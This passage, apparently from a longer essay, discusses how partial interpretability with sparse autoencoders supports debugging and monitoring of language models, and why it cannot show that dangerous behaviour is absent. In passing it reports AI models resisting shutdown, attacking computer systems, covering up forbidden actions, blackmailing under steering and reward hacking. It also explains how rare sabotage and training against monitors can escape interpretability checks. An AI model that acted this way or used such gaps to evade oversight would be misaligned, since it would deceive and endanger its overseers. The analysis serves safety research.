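Explaining one bad answer, however well, would not establish any of these claims. The argument for partial explanation therefore applies to debugging, but not to everything developers want from safety research.

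### Where the gaps fall

A dictionary with large gaps can still contain the features behind a behaviour if most of the gaps are elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues think this is often the case. In their view, a network has some legible structure that contains the main factors driving its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for its performance. They attribute interpretability's successes so far to the legible part, and say researchers have made little progress on the rest.

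An SAE can add a lot to a model's loss and still be good for diagnosis if a few large effects account for most of a bad answer. Suppose two features together contribute 7 units to the answer's score, and a thousand small effects contribute another 3. A dictionary with only those two features misses almost all of the causes by number, but it has the ones a developer would most want to know about. Leaving out the small effects can still raise the loss a lot across ordinary text, where every prediction depends on many of them.

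However, some of what SAEs leave unexplained is meaningful. Nanda and colleagues note that larger SAEs capture concepts that were part of the error in smaller ones. There is also reason to expect gaps in the areas that matter for safety.

SAE training favours common concepts, so an SAE may miss dangerous behaviour, which may be rare. In the game with the hidden objective, the SAE had features for the model's quirks but none for the objective that connected them.

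Another reason is that developers may create the gaps by acting on what they find. A commenter on Leo Gao's defence of full reverse-engineering, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), argues that using an interpretability signal favours behaviour that the signal misses. If developers repeatedly train away whatever a dictionary reveals, the bad behaviour that survives will tend to be the kind that the dictionary doesn't capture. The commenter adds that developers can slow this down, for example by using the signal to choose between versions of a model instead of training directly against it. In BLOCK-EM, misalignment returned after long training despite a penalty on the features that usually caused it, which suggests that the concern is realistic.

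Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda in 2025, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided they use other techniques to fill the gaps. How much it helps depends on why the rest are missed. Suppose a dictionary has features for 90% of concepts, and each feature works on 90% of the occasions when the model uses its concept. A concept chosen at random then has an 81% chance of being noticed on one occasion. If the model uses it on ten occasions, and the failures are independent, the chance of noticing it at least once rises to almost exactly 90%. More occasions can't raise it further, because the other 10% of concepts have no feature.

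### What an intervention can confirm

Testing how a feature affects a model's behaviour can show that the feature matters even when most of the dictionary is wrong or missing. Nanda and colleagues give an example from Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models invent facts. They found features that seemed to be active on a person or thing only if the model knew facts about it, and others that seemed to be active only if it didn't. They guessed that the model represents whether it recognises something. Steering with these features made the model invent answers where it would normally have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions.

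This result is more convincing because Obeso and Ferrando's search for the features did not involve refusals, so the effect on refusals was a real prediction. If they had searched for a vector that changes how often a model admits ignorance, they could easily have found one, because many kinds of interference would do that.

For the same reason, Nanda and colleagues want researchers to check their explanations against something outside interpretability. If a feature has some causal effect and its examples look like evaluation awareness, they consider that weak evidence that the feature represents evaluation awareness. The evidence is better if steering with a vector made from prompts about evaluation makes a model more likely to blackmail someone.

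Steering results like this one do not show whether the features caused a particular invented fact. Removing the features in that case would test this more directly, but the result can mislead because networks often compensate for damage, an effect researchers call self-repair.

For example, suppose one component adds 3 to the score of a bad answer. A backup component adds nothing while the first one is working, but adds 2 when it is gone. Removing the first component then lowers the score by only 1, so it appears to matter a third as much as it did. If the backup added 3, removal would have no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the component had nothing to do with the answer. Nanda and colleagues list self-repair among the reasons complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. Self-repair is less of a problem when removing a feature stops the behaviour, because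 that is good evidence that the feature matters, whether or not a backup exists. A removal that changes nothing is weak evidence either way.

An intervention can also create the behaviour it was meant to reveal, for example if the steering vector contains a concept related to misalignment. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion that it was being tested, but they consider it important to check for.

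How researchers choose the vector affects this risk. If they tried many vectors and kept the one that produced the most blackmail, they would be selecting for vectors that induce blackmail. Nanda and colleagues therefore say researchers should choose vectors only by how well they suppress the suspicion, so that the rate of misbehaviour remains an independent measurement.

### Showing that something is absent

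An incomplete dictionary of features can still support a diagnosis, because one feature that passes the tests is enough to show that something is present in the model. But a claim that something is absent, such as "This model has no plan to deceive its users", could be wrong if the dictionary is missing even one feature. This is the main argument against relying on partial explanations, and it applies fully to enumerative safety, the hope of checking a complete list of a model's features for dangerous ones.

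Marks accepts this. He had not realised how many people were excited about SAEs mainly as a step towards enumerative safety. He thinks those people can reasonably feel that SAEs have fallen short, and says they "probably do have a big update to make".

Some claims that look like diagnoses also say that something is absent. A researcher needs to find only the toxic persona feature to say that it helped to produce an answer, but needs to know about everything else in the model to say that nothing else did. A commenter on Gao's post goes further, arguing that a perfect answer to any specific question about a model requires an argument that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer.

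Loss recovered cannot supply that argument, because it is an average. Suppose that on one token in a million, a model writes a command that sabotages a program. It gives that token a probability of 0.74, but with the SAE inserted the probability falls to 0.005, because the dictionary has no feature for whatever drives the sabotage. The loss on the token rises by

ln(0.74 / 0.005) = 5 nats

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The average loss over all tokens rises by

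5 / 1,000,000 = 0.000005

In the earlier example, deleting the activation raised the loss by 8.00, so missing the sabotage would lower loss recovered by about 0.00006 percentage points. The SAE in that example recovered 98% of the loss and left a gap of 0.16, which is as large as the gap from missing 32,000 behaviours like this one. Even an SAE that recovered 99.9999% would leave a gap of 0.000008, so it could still miss the sabotage entirely.

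Researchers would also have trouble measuring such a small change. If the SAE's effect on the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.5, its average over 10 million tokens has a standard error of about 0.00016, more than thirty times the change itself. A service that generated a billion tokens a day would still produce the sabotage about a thousand times a day.

Measuring the loss only on examples of sabotage would reveal the 5-nat gap, but anyone who has such examples already knows about the behaviour.

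Closing the loss gap completely would not provide assurance either. The measurement covers only the text that researchers tried, so it might miss a behaviour that depends on an unusual trigger. A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well with mostly the wrong features, and even the right features would need accurate labels. A complete and accurate list would still not show how the model uses each concept. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

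Diagnosis also does not require closing the loss gap. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o was far from complete, but it contained a feature that could be used to cause or reduce emergent misalignment. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to either use, since a diagnosis can be correct despite a large gap, and a model can still behave dangerously when the gap is tiny.

A partial explanation can still strengthen the case that a model is not dangerous. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and a search through SAE features misses half. If the two methods fail independently, only 5% of dangerous models get past both. But if the SAE search misses every model that the behavioural tests miss, 10% still get past and the search adds nothing. An incomplete tool therefore adds assurance only if it catches some of the dangerous models that other tools miss, and reconstruction error doesn't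 measure that.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Marks is unsure whether exhaustive, detailed interpretability would be much more useful than the vague, approximate kind. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the vague kind should already be useful.

An incomplete explanation is plausibly useful for tasks where value grows gradually with how much is explained. A dictionary that contains the causes of 40% of a developer's bugs is useful, and one that contains 80% is about twice as useful. This is less plausible for tasks with a threshold, such as showing that a model has no dangerous concepts. A list of 80% of the model's concepts is hardly better evidence of that than a list of 40%, so interpretability could be of little use for this purpose until it is nearly complete. Marks expects most of the value to come from gradual tasks, and people who disagree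 with him about that have no reason to accept his conclusion.

Sceptics can also test Marks's position. If vague interpretability should already be useful, then failures to beat simple methods count against the whole field, and Marks accepts this. He says that when an ordinary method matches an SAE, people should usually conclude both that SAEs are less impressive and that interpretability in general is needed less than they thought. He counts linear probes as an ordinary method if people use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they find.

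For similar reasons, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced the team's shift to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measuring progress on concrete tasks.

Part of the reason was their experience with SAEs. They had improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but could not say what a lower, nonzero error meant or how low it had to be for any particular use. They felt that in the first six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper they had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. They learned much more from trying to use SAEs, even though many of the results, such as those on probes for harmful requests, were disappointing.

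They now use "proxy tasks", which researchers can measure on today's models in place of goals they can't yet study. For example, they want future models to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, so they try to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model. They start with the simplest methods, including prompts, probes and reading the model's reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. They would also judge attempts at full reverse-engineering by what people can do with the results, not by approximation error.

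Proxy tasks can mislead as well. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark but fail to detect real strategic deception.

Critics worry that the new strategy will discourage open-ended research. One commenter on the post argues that open-ended curiosity often drives the most important scientific work, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues say this might be right, and that members of their own team disagree about it. They think some researchers should do such work, but expect too many to choose it because they find it most appealing.

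*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an online critique, objects more specifically that interpretability methods are judged by the same scores as simpler methods, despite having drawbacks that simpler methods don't. Research then survives if it beats the simpler method, whether or not it helped anyone understand the model. According to the critique, natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. The second criticism is too harsh, because an auditor can use a description as a lead and check it by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

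Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of SAE scaling, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* as a personal view four days after the DeepMind post. One of Gao's two reasons for trying to understand networks fully is that it could settle questions that behaviour alone leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming. Gao compares this to debugging software. A programmer who prints a few values at a time slowly builds up a picture that may be wrong. A debugger, which shows what the program is doing as it runs, often reveals at once that several assumptions were mistaken.

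The other reason to understand why a safety method works is that future AI may be very different from current models. People who understand the method have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that research needs measurable progress, but proposes much harder measurements. One is to write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict its strength from the explanation alone, and put the predicted strengths into the model. If the explanations are complete, the model should perform as well as before. Unlike ordinary loss recovered, this test doesn't give full credit to features that nobody understands. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests that Gao and others can devise, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

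As evidence of progress, Gao cites studies of how models complete simple sentences. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one such behaviour, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team did this by training new models designed to be simple inside, and has not yet shown that the approach works on existing models. Gao thinks it could lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model.

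The commenter who raised the problem of hidden structure is not convinced that full understanding is possible, because a model contains far too much detail for one person to hold in mind. Self-repair makes it difficult even to get an answer more reliable than a pragmatic method would give, and the commenter sees little reason to call that narrower goal ambitious. The commenter still wants such research to continue, partly because it is more likely to apply to very different AI systems, and suspects that the two sides would mostly agree about what to do.

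They also agree about the loss gap. The DeepMind team no longer treats reconstruction error as a goal. In a 2024 reply to Bushnaq, Gao had proposed judging SAEs both by reconstruction and by how well people can explain when each feature is active.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives a different reason for optimism about full understanding. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that a network's own neurons are its natural parts. Almost no neurons were interpretable in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model that early researchers studied closely. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change to the size or training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls his view of neural networks in general a working hypothesis.

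If he is right, much of the argument about reconstruction error becomes irrelevant, because a model's neurons reproduce its MLPs exactly. It would still be hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour. People would have to describe every neuron correctly and work out what the neurons do together, and the behaviour could depend on a combination nobody had examined.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI now want from interpretability

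Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the early work on SAEs, has also moved away from seeking a complete explanation. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus mainly on a long-term plan to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise.

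One reason is that AI systems have caused more incidents that need explaining. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to explain these particular behaviours, including what the model was "thinking" at the time and what led to its decision.

The other main reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens one argument for simple methods. The DeepMind team could easily explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because the model had written down its confusion. If a future model doesn't do this, people will need to look at its activations,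 even with imperfect tools.

A partial explanation is less likely to be enough for monitoring than for debugging, because people may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Lindsey's team has made progress in translating activations into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

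OpenAI has turned to Goodfire for help. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* that OpenAI's leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition.

Goodfire is one of the four organisations in the November 2026 assessments. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own platform to analyse models' internals. The work is mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

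Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability, but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That description is fair, because the project's findings go mainly to OpenAI. Goodfire's role is therefore quite different from Apollo's. Goodfire will mostly look for the causes of problems so that OpenAI can fix them, while Apollo will assess whether OpenAI can justify its claims that certain problems are absent.

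The agreement is good evidence that a leading developer wants partial explanations, but weaker evidence that it wants SAEs. OpenAI mentions model internals in its description of the work, but no particular method. Goodfire's researchers have recently argued for studying neurons directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes to monitor whether a model is cheating on a task.
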